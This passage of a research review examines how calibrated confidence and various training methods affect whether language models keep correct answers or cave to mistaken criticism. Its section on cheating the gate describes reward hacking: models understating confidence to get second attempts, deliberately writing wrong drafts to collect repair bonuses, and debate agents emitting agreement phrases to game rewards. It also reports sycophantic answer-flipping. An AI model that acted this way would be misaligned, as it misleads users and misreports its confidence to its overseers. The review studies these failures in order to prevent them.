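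Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The ranking did transfer to a useful degree, but the model was still far too confident. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, while its ECE implies an average confidence of around one half. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have defended many wrong answers. The critic network's estimates ranked the answers slightly better (AUROC 0.734) but were less well calibrated (ECE 0.665).

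Trained confidence can also be too low. Guo, Gu and colleagues' trained Llama model got 68.4% of its TriviaQA answers right, but its confidence averaged 0.55 on the right ones and 0.33 on the wrong ones, or about 0.48 overall. A threshold that suits the harder question sets would reopen many correct trivia answers and expose them to harmful flips. Using confidence to decide when to look up documents still worked well overall. The untrained model looked up documents for 13% of questions and got 21.8% exactly right, while the trained one looked them up for 48% and got 41.6% right. But a document usually adds information, which a mistaken objection does not, and these studies didn't measure what happens to the repaired confidence after someone objects.

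## How can training tie the decision to revise to the model's confidence?

Accurate confidence helps a model decide when to revise only if the decision depends on that confidence. Most training against sycophancy uses examples of holding firm or giving way that don't record how confident the model was.

### Training that ignores confidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured what this does to four open models. (This is a different group from the one that developed DCPO.) Each model first answered a question alone. When the draft was right, a simulated user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, the user supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer. In a third version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The table averages results over four datasets covering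 common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact checking and algebra.

| Model, before further training | Correct drafts abandoned under pressure | Wrong drafts corrected, given a note | Wrong drafts corrected, note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

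Ma, Zou and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on pairs of replies. One set rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, another rewarded adopting the right answer from a note, and a joint set combined the two. Training on pressure alone often made models keep their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. On fact checking, Llama-3.1 abandoned correct answers 33 points less often but also corrected wrong ones 49 to 54 points less often. Training on notes alone could make models more willing to change both. On algebra, the same model corrected its errors 15 points more often but also gave in to pressure 12 points more often.

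Joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It worked best for Llama-3.1 on obscure facts, where harmful flips fell by 47 points and corrections rose by 14 to 20. It worked worst for Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well before training but yielded more afterwards on three of the four datasets.

These mixed results are worse than they look, because joint training often failed to teach even a shortcut that the task allowed. Every pressure message followed a correct draft and every note followed a wrong one, so a model could have done well by keeping its answer unless the message contained a note. That policy doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and it would fail when a user rightly doubts a wrong draft or supplies a false note.

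Part of the reason may be that the same model components drive both yielding and correcting. The researchers estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the shift between the right and wrong answers. On the misconceptions dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for correcting. The average changes in activation also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). However, the baseline was a conversation with no second message, so the overlap includes the effects of any follow-up message. Removing the shared part of the two directions and steering each behaviour separately improved both in 10 of 36 settings, up from 5.

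Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had tried balanced training two years earlier. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), two small models argued over trivia questions, with prompts that told them to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility and to listen either willingly or stubbornly. Each reply became a branch of a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was right and another for every right answer further down its branch, and the higher-scoring of two alternative replies became the preferred one. Examples of resisting were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the set before training with DPO. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

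| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept persuasion only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist persuasion only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Resist-only training had the lowest misinformation rate but damaged the model's first answers, whose accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 28 points. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

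The analysis found that a trained model switched when it gave the proposed answer a high probability and its own a low one. The other speaker's apparent confidence and the original model's uncertainty mattered less. Balanced training therefore seems to have produced a comparison much like the truth margin of De Marez and colleagues, without any confidence labels. But the comparison needs two named answers, so it can't be made when someone objects without proposing an alternative.

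### Four ways to bring confidence in

Four methods build uncertainty into the training or the gate. CoFiRe (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Confident First, Reflective Second*), CAMEL (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *CAMEL*), SMART (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*) and verifiable-belief training (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*) all do this. Only SMART trains on messages from a user who disagrees.

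| Method | Task | What the labels give | What earns reward | What decides whether to revise or continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiRe | Questions about videos | The correct option | A right first answer; separately, a revision that fixes an error | A choice the model writes next to a stated confidence |
| CAMEL | Picking the better of two replies | The preferred reply | A right final verdict | The gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts |
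| SMART | Questions with user pushback | The correct answer | A right final answer, and steps that reduce uncertainty | No gate; uncertainty sets how widely to search for training examples |
| Verifiable beliefs | Visual puzzles | The exact chance of each answer, given the evidence so far | Continuing while several answers remain possible, then committing | The model's own action, after it lists the answers still possible |

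### Paying for a right first answer

CoFiRe starts from a flaw in the obvious reward. Suppose training pays only for a correct final answer. With draft accuracy A, repair rate R and break rate B as before, the expected reward is

$$A(1-B) + (1-A)R = R + (1-R-B)\,A$$

A correct draft therefore earns only 1 − R − B more expected reward than an incorrect one. If revision repairs 30% of errors (R = 0.3) and breaks 10% of correct answers (B = 0.1), raising draft accuracy by ten points raises the reward by only six. At a repair rate of 60%, it raises the reward by three. The better a model gets at repairing its errors, the less training pushes it to avoid them. Careless revision also weakens this pressure, because a correct draft earns less if the model is likely to break it.

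Other plausible rewards are worse. If training rewards the improvement from draft to final answer, the expected reward is R − (R + B)A, which falls as drafts get better. If training instead rewards the final answer and adds a bonus c for each repair, a correct draft is worth 1 − B − R(1 + c) more than a wrong one. At the rates above, that difference reaches zero when c is 2, and with a larger bonus the model gets more reward by writing a wrong draft first. The formulas hold R and B fixed, although in practice both would change as the drafts improved.

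Lin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. It watches a coarse preview of a video, looks at up to eight sharper frames and commits to a first answer. The gate then writes a confidence score and chooses whether to trust the answer, look at the same frames again, or fetch new ones, once or in up to three rounds. The new frames take the place of a critique. The gate had learned to write confidence scores in earlier supervised training, with targets based on whether the answer was right.

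CoFiRe gives each stage its own reward. The text of the first answer gets credit only for that answer's correctness. The gate and the revision earn 1 for a helpful flip, −1.5 for a harmful flip and −0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another, less a small charge for fetching frames. In the notation used earlier, a harmful flip costs k = 1.5 times what a helpful one gains. CoFiRe has three further protections:

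- A floor on first-answer accuracy, ten points below that of a frozen reference model. Below the floor, the weight on being right first rises.
- Extra supervised training on questions that the reference model had answered correctly.
- A correction to each update, which removes whatever part of the revision training would make first answers worse.

The comparison method rewarded the whole response for a correct final answer and added a bonus for repairs. The table gives the accuracy of the first and final answers on three video benchmarks.

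| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.4%, 60.1% | 65.9%, 65.5% | 58.3%, 57.6% |
| Final-answer reward | 60.3%, 60.8% | 65.9%, 67.8% | 57.9%, 61.2% |
| CoFiRe | 64.2%, 64.5% | 69.9%, 71.2% | 62.3%, 65.2% |

Under the final-answer reward, first answers stopped improving but hardly got worse, so Lin and colleagues' term "confidence erosion" overstates the problem. By "confidence" they mean the measured accuracy of the first answer, not the model's own estimate. Separate credit, which directly addresses the flaw in the formula, raised first-answer accuracy on Video-MME by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the supervised training on known correct answers and 1.2 for the corrected updates. Adding the floor moved first-answer accuracy from 62.3% to 62.4% and lowered final accuracy by 0.2 points. Each setting had a single training run, so differences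 this small may be noise, and some of CoFiRe's advantage may come from the extra supervision.

The gate did much less well. Its stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.68. A second signal, based on how well the fetched frames matched each option, separated helpful flips from harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's own confidence is too weak a signal for deciding when to keep an answer.

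On Video-MME, the gate triggered a single round of frame fetching for 424 questions. The first answers to these were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% overall, so the gate did pick out doubtful answers. Revision then fixed 56 wrong answers (26%) and broke 47 right ones (22%). At those rates, revision improves accuracy only when fewer than 54% of the first answers are right, which is only slightly above the 49.8% observed. Under CoFiRe's own reward, these revisions score 56 − 1.5 × 47 = −14.5, before the penalty for replacing one wrong answer with another, so keeping all 424 first answers would have scored higher.

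One of the 47 cases shows why a low-confidence answer can be worth keeping. The model correctly gave the distance a traveller covered between Los Angeles and New York, but it relied on general knowledge, so the gate correctly assigned the answer low confidence. The search for evidence then returned a graphic on the length of the American rail network in 1916. The figure in the graphic matched one of the other options, and the model switched to that wrong answer.

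Raising the penalty for a harmful flip from 1.5 to 2 cut the share of questions sent for new frames by a third and lowered final accuracy. Even larger penalties nearly eliminated the searches. This follows from the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the average reward for revising was zero at a penalty of about 1.43. Above that, revising every answer earns less than revising none, so a gate that can't tell good revisions from bad ones does best by never triggering a revision.

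The gate's reward also has a flaw. During training, the model writes a revision even when the gate keeps the first answer, and the gate receives that revision's reward. The gate can therefore lose 1.5 in reward for correctly keeping a right answer if the revision makes it wrong, even though no user would see that revision.

### A gate on token probabilities

CAMEL trains a judge, built on Qwen3-14B, to decide which of two replies to a question is better, a task that other training methods rely on. The judge first outputs a one-letter verdict, and the gap between the log-probabilities of the two letters serves as its confidence. If the gap is at least 5, the verdict is final. Otherwise the judge writes a short reflection and a second verdict. A gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the judge reconsiders every verdict to which it assigns less than 99.3% probability.

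Zhu and colleagues planted the first verdict during training. Every example appeared twice, once with reply A already chosen and once with reply B, so the planted verdict was wrong exactly half the time. The reward was 1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Always agreeing with the planted verdict or always reversing it scores zero on average, so the model has to judge the replies again to do better. Only the reflection and the final verdict received credit.

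| Average over three benchmarks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First verdict only | 76.8% |
| Reflect when the gap is below 5 | 81.1% |
| Always reflect | 82.9% |

The gate captured about 70% of the benefit of reflection and greatly reduced the amount of text generated, but it lost 1.8 points by skipping reflection on the other verdicts. On average, reflection improved even the verdicts to which the judge gave more than 99% probability. Those probabilities must have been too high, and reflection must rarely have made a correct verdict wrong.

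Zhu and colleagues call the planted verdicts crucial, but their results only weakly support this. A version trained without them, with twice as many attempts per example to compensate, scored 82.7% when it always reflected and 79.2% without reflection. The second score is higher than the 76.8% of CAMEL's first verdicts. The formula for a correct draft would lead us to expect this gap when the first verdict earns no reward.

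Planted verdicts also remove the link between confidence and revision that a gate needs, because the planted letter does not depend on what the model believed. Training therefore gives the model no reason to defend a verdict it was sure of, and confidence matters only through the threshold that software applies afterwards. Although no reward was applied to the first verdict, the judge's confidence was lower after training than before, so the same threshold reopened more verdicts. After any such training, the confidence has to be measured again and the threshold reset, as Xie and colleagues' results also imply.

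### Uncertainty as a guide to training examples

SMART uses uncertainty earlier, to choose what the model learns from. After a user objects to the model's answer, SMART explores many ways the model could reason its way to a reply. At each step it follows every token in the smallest set of next tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, so it explores more branches when the model is less certain. Each step earns a reward for how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, and a correct final answer earns more. SMART then trains the model on the resulting examples with reinforcement learning.

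SMART training made these models surprisingly resistant to pushback, given their age. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.8% of questions correctly when nobody objected and 13.2% after an objection. After training, it answered 59.6% correctly despite the objection. Llama 2's accuracy after an objection rose from 12.4% to 51.6%, compared with 55.6% when nobody objected.

The trained models were also open to correction. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The SMART version of Qwen2.5 accepted 79.6% of these suggestions, compared with 46.7% after fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with users and 50.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Without a figure for the untrained model, it isn't clear whether SMART made Qwen less open to correction.

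These results don't show that the model learned to use its confidence to decide when to revise. The training changed how it reasons after an objection, and it may simply work through the question again, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with arithmetic. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of widening the search under uncertainty from that of the rewards for each step. Resistance to objections also depended partly on their wording. When the user said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect" instead of the usual objection, the Llama 2 model's accuracy was 38.9%.

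### Rewarding the decision itself

The clearest evidence that training can make a model act on its own belief comes from agents that gather information. Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models to play visual puzzles. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is hidden under one of four cups, and the agent can lift a cup or give its answer. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible.

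When the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several answers, untrained models committed to one anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't fix this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer.

The program that runs the puzzle contains its rules, so it can compute the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, leaving a 50% chance that it is under each of the other two. Sin and colleagues base the reward on these probabilities, so lifting another cup earns about 0 and naming cup 4 earns about −7.4, whether or not the cylinder is there.

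After training, agents committed on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list named several answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 points, including on two benchmarks not used in training. The agents improved mainly because they kept looking until they had more evidence. Their lists did not become consistently more accurate.

A comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model shows which part of the reward mattered. The last column covers a set of robot tasks that have no exact probabilities.

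| What the reward scored | Training puzzles | New visual worlds | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained, with lists) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| The list only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| The action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| The list and the action | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding accurate beliefs did not improve the decisions. This suggests that the calibration training described earlier won't by itself make a model defend the answers it is sure of, so the decision to revise needs its own reward.

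Scoring the list made agents' decisions to commit depend less on the evidence. On turns where the list named one answer, agents rewarded for both list and action committed 98% of the time when the evidence had narrowed to one answer and 95% of the time when it hadn't. Agents rewarded only for the action committed 83% and 44% of the time, respectively. The action-only agents evidently acted on doubts that their lists left out, so a gate that reads only what the model writes may lose information that the model would otherwise use.

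### How a model could cheat the gate

If low reported confidence triggers revision, a model can get a second attempt by reporting less confidence than it has. This is harmless only if doing so doesn't increase the model's reward in training.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward that could encourage a model to write a wrong draft on purpose. In the second stage, a text model earns a reward for a correct final answer plus a revision reward. The revision reward is highest when a revision fixes a wrong draft, lower for useless and unnecessary revisions, lowest for harmful ones, and exactly 0 when the model doesn't revise. If the reward for a correct answer and the bonus for a fix are both 1, a model that is right the first time earns 1, while a model that corrects a wrong draft earns 2. A model that knows the answer therefore earns the most by writing a wrong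 draft first. Reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does sometimes, so training may never find this strategy, but nothing in the reward discourages it. CoFiRe's separate credit does discourage it, because the bonus for a fix isn't credited to the text of the wrong draft.

A model can also cheat more subtly by understating its confidence in a good draft. The scoring rule described earlier penalises this, since a model whose true chance of being right is a loses (p − a)² by reporting p instead. Guo, Gu and colleagues showed that this reward works for confidence alone, but the penalty may not be large enough to prevent understatement when a low report also brings a second attempt.

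Suppose the gate reopens drafts with confidence below 0.7, and reopening a draft earns 0.04 more reward on average than keeping it. If confidence is scored by squared error, the model gains by reporting just under 0.7 for any draft whose true chance of being correct is between 0.7 and 0.9, because the misreport loses less than (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Training can remove this incentive in two ways. One is to count fixes and breaks at their true value and set the threshold at the break-even point, so that reopening a draft above it loses reward on average. The other is to withhold the revision reward from the words that state the confidence, as DCPO does with the correctness reward.

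Even when each task gets separate credit, the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so its confidence can still drift. CAMEL's confidence shifted without any reward. CAMEL reads confidence from token probabilities, which makes it harder for the model to learn to understate its confidence but doesn't prevent this drift.

Training can also teach models to skip the discussion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains agents that debate a question, with rewards for both correctness and confidence. During training, the agents stopped responding to one another's reasoning and confidence and gave only a final answer. To counter this, the paper adds a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical", but a model can produce these without considering the other agents' reasoning.

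### A proposed recipe

No published study appears to have trained a text model to respond to both mistaken and valid critiques according to its confidence in its own draft. Yang and Yeung's training, described earlier, comes closest to teaching the decision to revise, but cues in the prompt supplied the evidence for the first answer. CoFiRe trains a gate and a revision together, but on videos and without a critic. The debating agents exchange answers and confidence, but they are rewarded for correctness and confidence, not for weighing one against the other.

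The recipe below is a proposal. Other researchers have tested most of its parts separately, and nobody has tested the whole.

1. **Train the draft and its confidence first.** The model answers each question several times and states a confidence before it sees any criticism, as in Bui's lists of claims. The scoring rule rewards both the answer and the honesty of the report, after a round of fine-tuning that gives the model practice at writing low numbers. The share of correct attempts gives each question a measured success rate. (An alternative is to correct confidence again at every turn with a small added network, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does.)

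2. **Generate critiques of known quality.** A simulated critic objects to a chosen share of right drafts (f) and wrong drafts (h), and the prompt states its record. The two rates vary between conversations. Some objections are bare and others give reasons, and reasons accompany mistaken objections as well as valid ones. This removes the shortcut in Ma, Zou and colleagues' data, since the form of the message no longer gives away whether the draft is right.

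3. **Write the revision every time.** As in CoFiRe, the model produces a revised answer during training even if it would have kept the draft. Comparing the two gives the repair and break rates for that kind of question.

4. **Reward the decision for its expected value.** Bayes' theorem turns the success rate, f and h into p, the chance that the draft is right after the objection. Revising earns (1 − p)R − kpB, where k is the cost of a harmful flip, and keeping earns 0.

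5. **Reward the revision separately.** Fixes and breaks count with the same weights as in the fourth step, and only the text of the revision receives the credit.

In the earlier example, an objection lowered a draft's chance of being right from 90% to 69%. Under the fourth step, the reward for revising that draft is about 0.05 if repairs and breaks are weighted equally. If the model gets a question right 97% of the time, its draft still has an 89% chance of being right after the same critic objects. With the same repair and break rates, the reward for revising that draft is about −0.05. A reward for the actual outcome would favour the same decisions on average, but it would be much noisier because any one revision either fixes the draft, breaks it or changes nothing. In Sin and colleagues' puzzles, the outcome reward did not improve on the untrained models.

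The expected gain is a better reward here than the logarithm that Sin and colleagues use, because a model can't always tell a question it gets right 90% of the time from one it always gets wrong with the same false answer. The expected gain averages correctly over such questions, provided the simulated critic objects at the stated rates. A logarithm would give too much weight to the extreme cases.

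The repair and break rates change as the model learns, so the trainers would have to measure them repeatedly. A separate scorer, rather than the model, could decide whether to revise. *Return or Revise?* (2026) found that, for answers drawn from retrieved documents, a scorer trained on whether revision helps did better than one trained on whether the draft is right. The threshold could also go in the prompt, so a user who trusts the critic more could raise it. Wu and colleagues failed to train a model to respond to such a threshold, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) has since trained a single model to answer or abstain according to a confidence level the user states.

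The larger risk is that the model can't tell well enough when it is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a study of how reply length affects self-correction, concludes that this ability limits the value of any such gate. If the gate's AUROC is 0.68, like that of CoFiRe's gate, the best policy in step 4 may be close to a fixed rule for each critic, and the model could learn that rule and ignore its confidence.

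A simple test can show whether a trained model uses its stated confidence to decide when to revise. The test replaces that confidence with a number from another question, keeps the draft and critique the same, and counts how many decisions change. If few change, the model is judging the critique, redoing the question, or relying on a sense of certainty that it doesn't write down. Changing the model's internal activations, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did for abstention, could help distinguish these explanations.

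## Should confidence be measured before or after the model reads the criticism?

The decision rule needs the model's confidence in its draft and the critic's hit and false-alarm rates separately. A model that reports its confidence after reading a critique has already combined them. For example, an objection from the earlier critic divides the odds that a draft is right by four. If the model starts at 96% confidence, the objection lowers the chance that the draft is right to 86%, still above the 80% needed to keep it. But if the gate treats that 86% as the initial confidence, it divides the odds by four again, gets 60%, and reopens the draft.

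Confidence measured after the model reads the criticism partly reflects pressure from the critic, because models don't update as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Gemma's confidence, for example, fell about 2.6 times too far when an adviser disagreed. If models did update correctly, the later measurement would be better, because it would account for both the critique's content and its author, and the gate could compare it directly with 80%.

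A language model has no memory outside its prompt, so software can measure its pre-criticism confidence at any time by leaving the criticism out. Choosing between before and after therefore means choosing whether the prompt includes the criticism.

### How criticism distorts the reading

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions. After each short answer, a simulated user sent one of eight messages chosen at random, such as "Are you certain about that?", an insult or a suggested alternative. The challenges continued until the model changed its answer or five turns had passed.

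The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The last two rows are trained probes, explained below.

| Confidence signal | First answer | Answer after one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.064 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| P(True) | 0.229 | 0.325 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.198 | 0.281 |
| Probe trained on all turns together | 0.066 | 0.213 |
| Probe trained turn by turn (MTCal) | 0.050 | 0.023 |

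Every untrained signal got worse when measured after the model read the criticism. A rise in confidence was also an unreliable sign that the answer was right. Across the three question sets, the model had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where token-probability confidence rose.

A separate comparison in the same study suggests that most of the increase in calibration error came from having the critique in the prompt. The researchers scored the same second answers, which had changed under pressure, with only the original question in the prompt, and confidence was about as well calibrated as it had been for the first answers. Llama's token-probability ECE was 0.076 for first answers and 0.081 for second ones, and in the other two models it rose by only about 0.01.

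Stated confidence can also stay high when it should fall. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), users argued vision-language models out of correct answers to spatial and physical problems. No model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. GPT-5.6 Luna's adjusted rate of giving in was 61 points in one condition, yet its confidence was 0.033 higher in its second answers than in its first.

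When confidence does fall, the drop may have little to do with whether the answer was right. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models remember where information came from. Corrective feedback lowered their confidence ratings, but accuracy on an item did not significantly predict the ratings. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) looked at models that changed their answers after hearing from other models. Their confidence fell further when the others were unanimous than when they were split, whether the unanimous group was right or wrong.

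A model's confidence may drift even without criticism. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three commercial models a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points over the five turns, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study also reports large changes in ECE, but these are hard to trust because it used 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended with no single correct answer. Gemini's ECE also fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when Harshavardhan asked the same questions again in fresh conversations. Models carry nothing over between separate conversations, so the drop probably comes from the scoring.

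### Different signals respond to different messages

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured four signals on the same conversations, using Qwen2.5-7B and 200 TriviaQA questions. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations on first answers and then left unchanged. A follow-up message either asked the model to answer again or challenged it and named a wrong answer. The table shows how far each signal moved on average, and how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones before and after the wrong suggestion.

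| Signal | Change after "answer again" | Change after a wrong suggestion | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Stated confidence fell whatever the user said, even when the user agreed, so it mostly tracked the length of the conversation. Token-probability confidence rose when the model repeated itself, probably because words already in the prompt are easier to predict. The probe's confidence score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept. A gate that used token probabilities or the probe after a follow-up would therefore receive rising confidence scores for a wrong answer.

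P(True) did much better. It barely changed when the user added nothing, and it still ranked answers well after the wrong suggestion. When that suggestion overturned a correct answer, P(True) fell by 0.85, so the model switched to an answer it rated as probably false. A gate could use that low rating to reject the revision, though nobody has tested this and the evidence comes from 30 overturned answers.

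These patterns are exploratory. Tran preregistered two predictions about confidence; one failed and the other was inconclusive. On four other models the signals still disagreed, but in different ways. For example, the probe's average reading fell in three of the four. P(True) also became less well calibrated in the Llama results above, which matters for a gate with a fixed threshold.

The same experiment shows that a bare objection can do more harm than good when the model answers briefly, without working through the question. After "I think that's wrong", Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 correct answers and fixed 12 of its 81 wrong ones. At those rates, reopening a draft improves expected accuracy only if the draft's chance of being right is below about 20%.

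### Repairing the reading afterwards

One solution is to measure confidence after the model reads the critique and then correct the measurement. MTCal, from the multi-turn calibration study, is a small two-layer network that computes a confidence from the language model's internal activations, without changing the language model.

Training sorts the answers from each turn into bins by token-probability confidence and finds the share of correct answers in each bin. The network learns to output that share. Because each turn has its own bins, the network can learn that a token probability of 0.9 after an insult corresponds to a different accuracy than 0.9 at the start. A version that pooled the turns had an ECE of 0.213 on Llama's second answers, compared with 0.023 for MTCal. A probe trained on TriviaQA also stayed well calibrated on the study's other two question sets.

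MTCal probably does less for discrimination. Every answer in a bin has the same target, so training doesn't directly reward the model for telling right answers from wrong ones within it. On TriviaQA, Llama's Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, 1 or 0) improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy would score 0.25 or lower. The study doesn't report AUROC, which measures discrimination directly.

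ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence to weigh the first answer against the new one as the model writes. At each step it scores the five most likely next tokens, giving 40% of the weight to the model's probability and 60% to MTCal's confidence. After a critique, it scores the new candidates and brings back those from the first turn. A token on both lists gets the sum of its two scores.

Suppose the draft's first token scores 0.7 before the objection and 0.4 after it. A new answer's first token, absent from the original list, scores 0.8 after the objection. The draft wins because its two scores add up to 1.1. Since each score is at most 1, a draft whose scores add up to more than 1 beats any answer whose first token wasn't on the original list, however good the critique.

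ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% at the first turn, before any criticism. The study plots accuracy at later turns but doesn't give figures. In those plots, ConfChat's accuracy stays fairly level and is higher than with either a system prompt that warns the model about misleading users or confidence-aware response generation (CARG), which shows the model its earlier confidence.

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARG, which computes token-probability confidence for every answer and writes the score next to that answer in the conversation history. Over eight rounds of varied challenges, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 74.8% with the scores and 71.3% without them. It had started at about 78%, so the scores prevented roughly half of the drop.

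Li, Miao and colleagues concentrated on questions the model had first answered correctly, so a method that made it keep every answer would also have done well. They didn't test CARG with invented scores, which would have shown whether the model used the information or just kept its answer when given a high number. The scores for later answers were also measured after the first challenge, and the researchers found that rude or challenging messages lowered confidence.

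ConfChat has a similar gap. None of its eight messages was designed to supply the right answer, so the study doesn't show how often ConfChat rejects a valid correction. ConfChat also needs access to the model's activations, assigns one confidence score to a whole answer, and has to score five candidates for every token.

### Writing confidence down first

The other solution is to fix the reading before the critique arrives, as Bui's lists of claims do. When the user replies, the agent consults this record, matches the message to the claims it concerns and follows one of four rules:

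| User's reply | Recorded confidence of 0.5 or more | Recorded confidence below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Ask one question before editing if several doubtful claims could be meant |
| Names a specific fault | Check it with tests or tools, and revise only if the check finds an error | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

Bui tested the effect of a bare objection without the record. Five Gemini models judged whether finished code met each of its requirements, and Bui then complained without naming a fault. Confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, though the strongest models lost more confidence on the requirements it did meet. Because the complaint came in both cases, it gave no evidence about the code and should not have changed the models' confidence.

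Without the record, the five models reversed a correct judgement 12.2% of the time (744 of 6,074). With it, they reversed only one of 6,130. This result is partly built into the test, because Bui counted only requirements that the agent had initially judged to be met, and the rules require the agent to keep such a claim when the complaint is vague.

The next table gives the rate of harmful flips after mistaken criticism, which Bui calls false reversals. It compares the weakest and strongest of the five models, without and with the record.

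| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, first set | 28.4%, 0% | 8.9%, 0% |
| Code review, second set | 8.6%, 0% | 10.4%, 0% |
| Professional reports and calculations | 93.3%, 6.7% | 0%, 6.7% |
| Very hard exam questions | 70.2%, 14.9% | 7.5%, 6.2% |
| Open-ended academic questions | 17.3%, 8.3% | 8.5%, 3.6% |

Argon gained a good deal on code review but little or nothing elsewhere. On the exam questions, its final accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.8%, while Flash-Lite's rose from 27.6% to 44.1%. On the reports, Argon passed 19 of 20 without the record and 18 with it. The record can't help much when a model seldom abandons correct work, and it can still hurt if the model holds on to a wrong draft.

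Bui achieved much of the same effect without a record by telling agents to stand firm unless the reply gave new evidence. In a separate set of runs on the exam questions, this instruction cut Flash-Lite's harmful flips from 70.9% to 29.1%, and the full method cut them to 3.6%. On the reports, Flash-Lite broke 14 of 15 correct drafts with no instruction, one with the instruction and none with the record. The record adds most when an answer has several parts and the agent has to keep track of which ones it has checked.

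### Does the timing matter?

The best test of timing used the reports. Each of the five models reviewed 20 finished drafts. Fifteen were correct and followed by mistaken criticism, and five were flawed and followed by a valid correction. In one version, the model wrote the same record under the same rules, but only after reading the criticism.

| Totals for five models | No record | Record written after the message | Record written before |
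|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts broken | 41 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 9 of 75 |
| Flawed drafts fixed | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Drafts passing at the end | 58 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

When models recorded their confidence after reading the criticism instead of before, the improvement was less than a quarter as large. Only the timing differed, so this is good evidence that the criticism distorts the record. The counts for a single model are less reliable. For example, without a record, Gemini 3.5 Flash turned all 15 correct drafts into wrong ones in these runs, but only 9 of 15 in another set.

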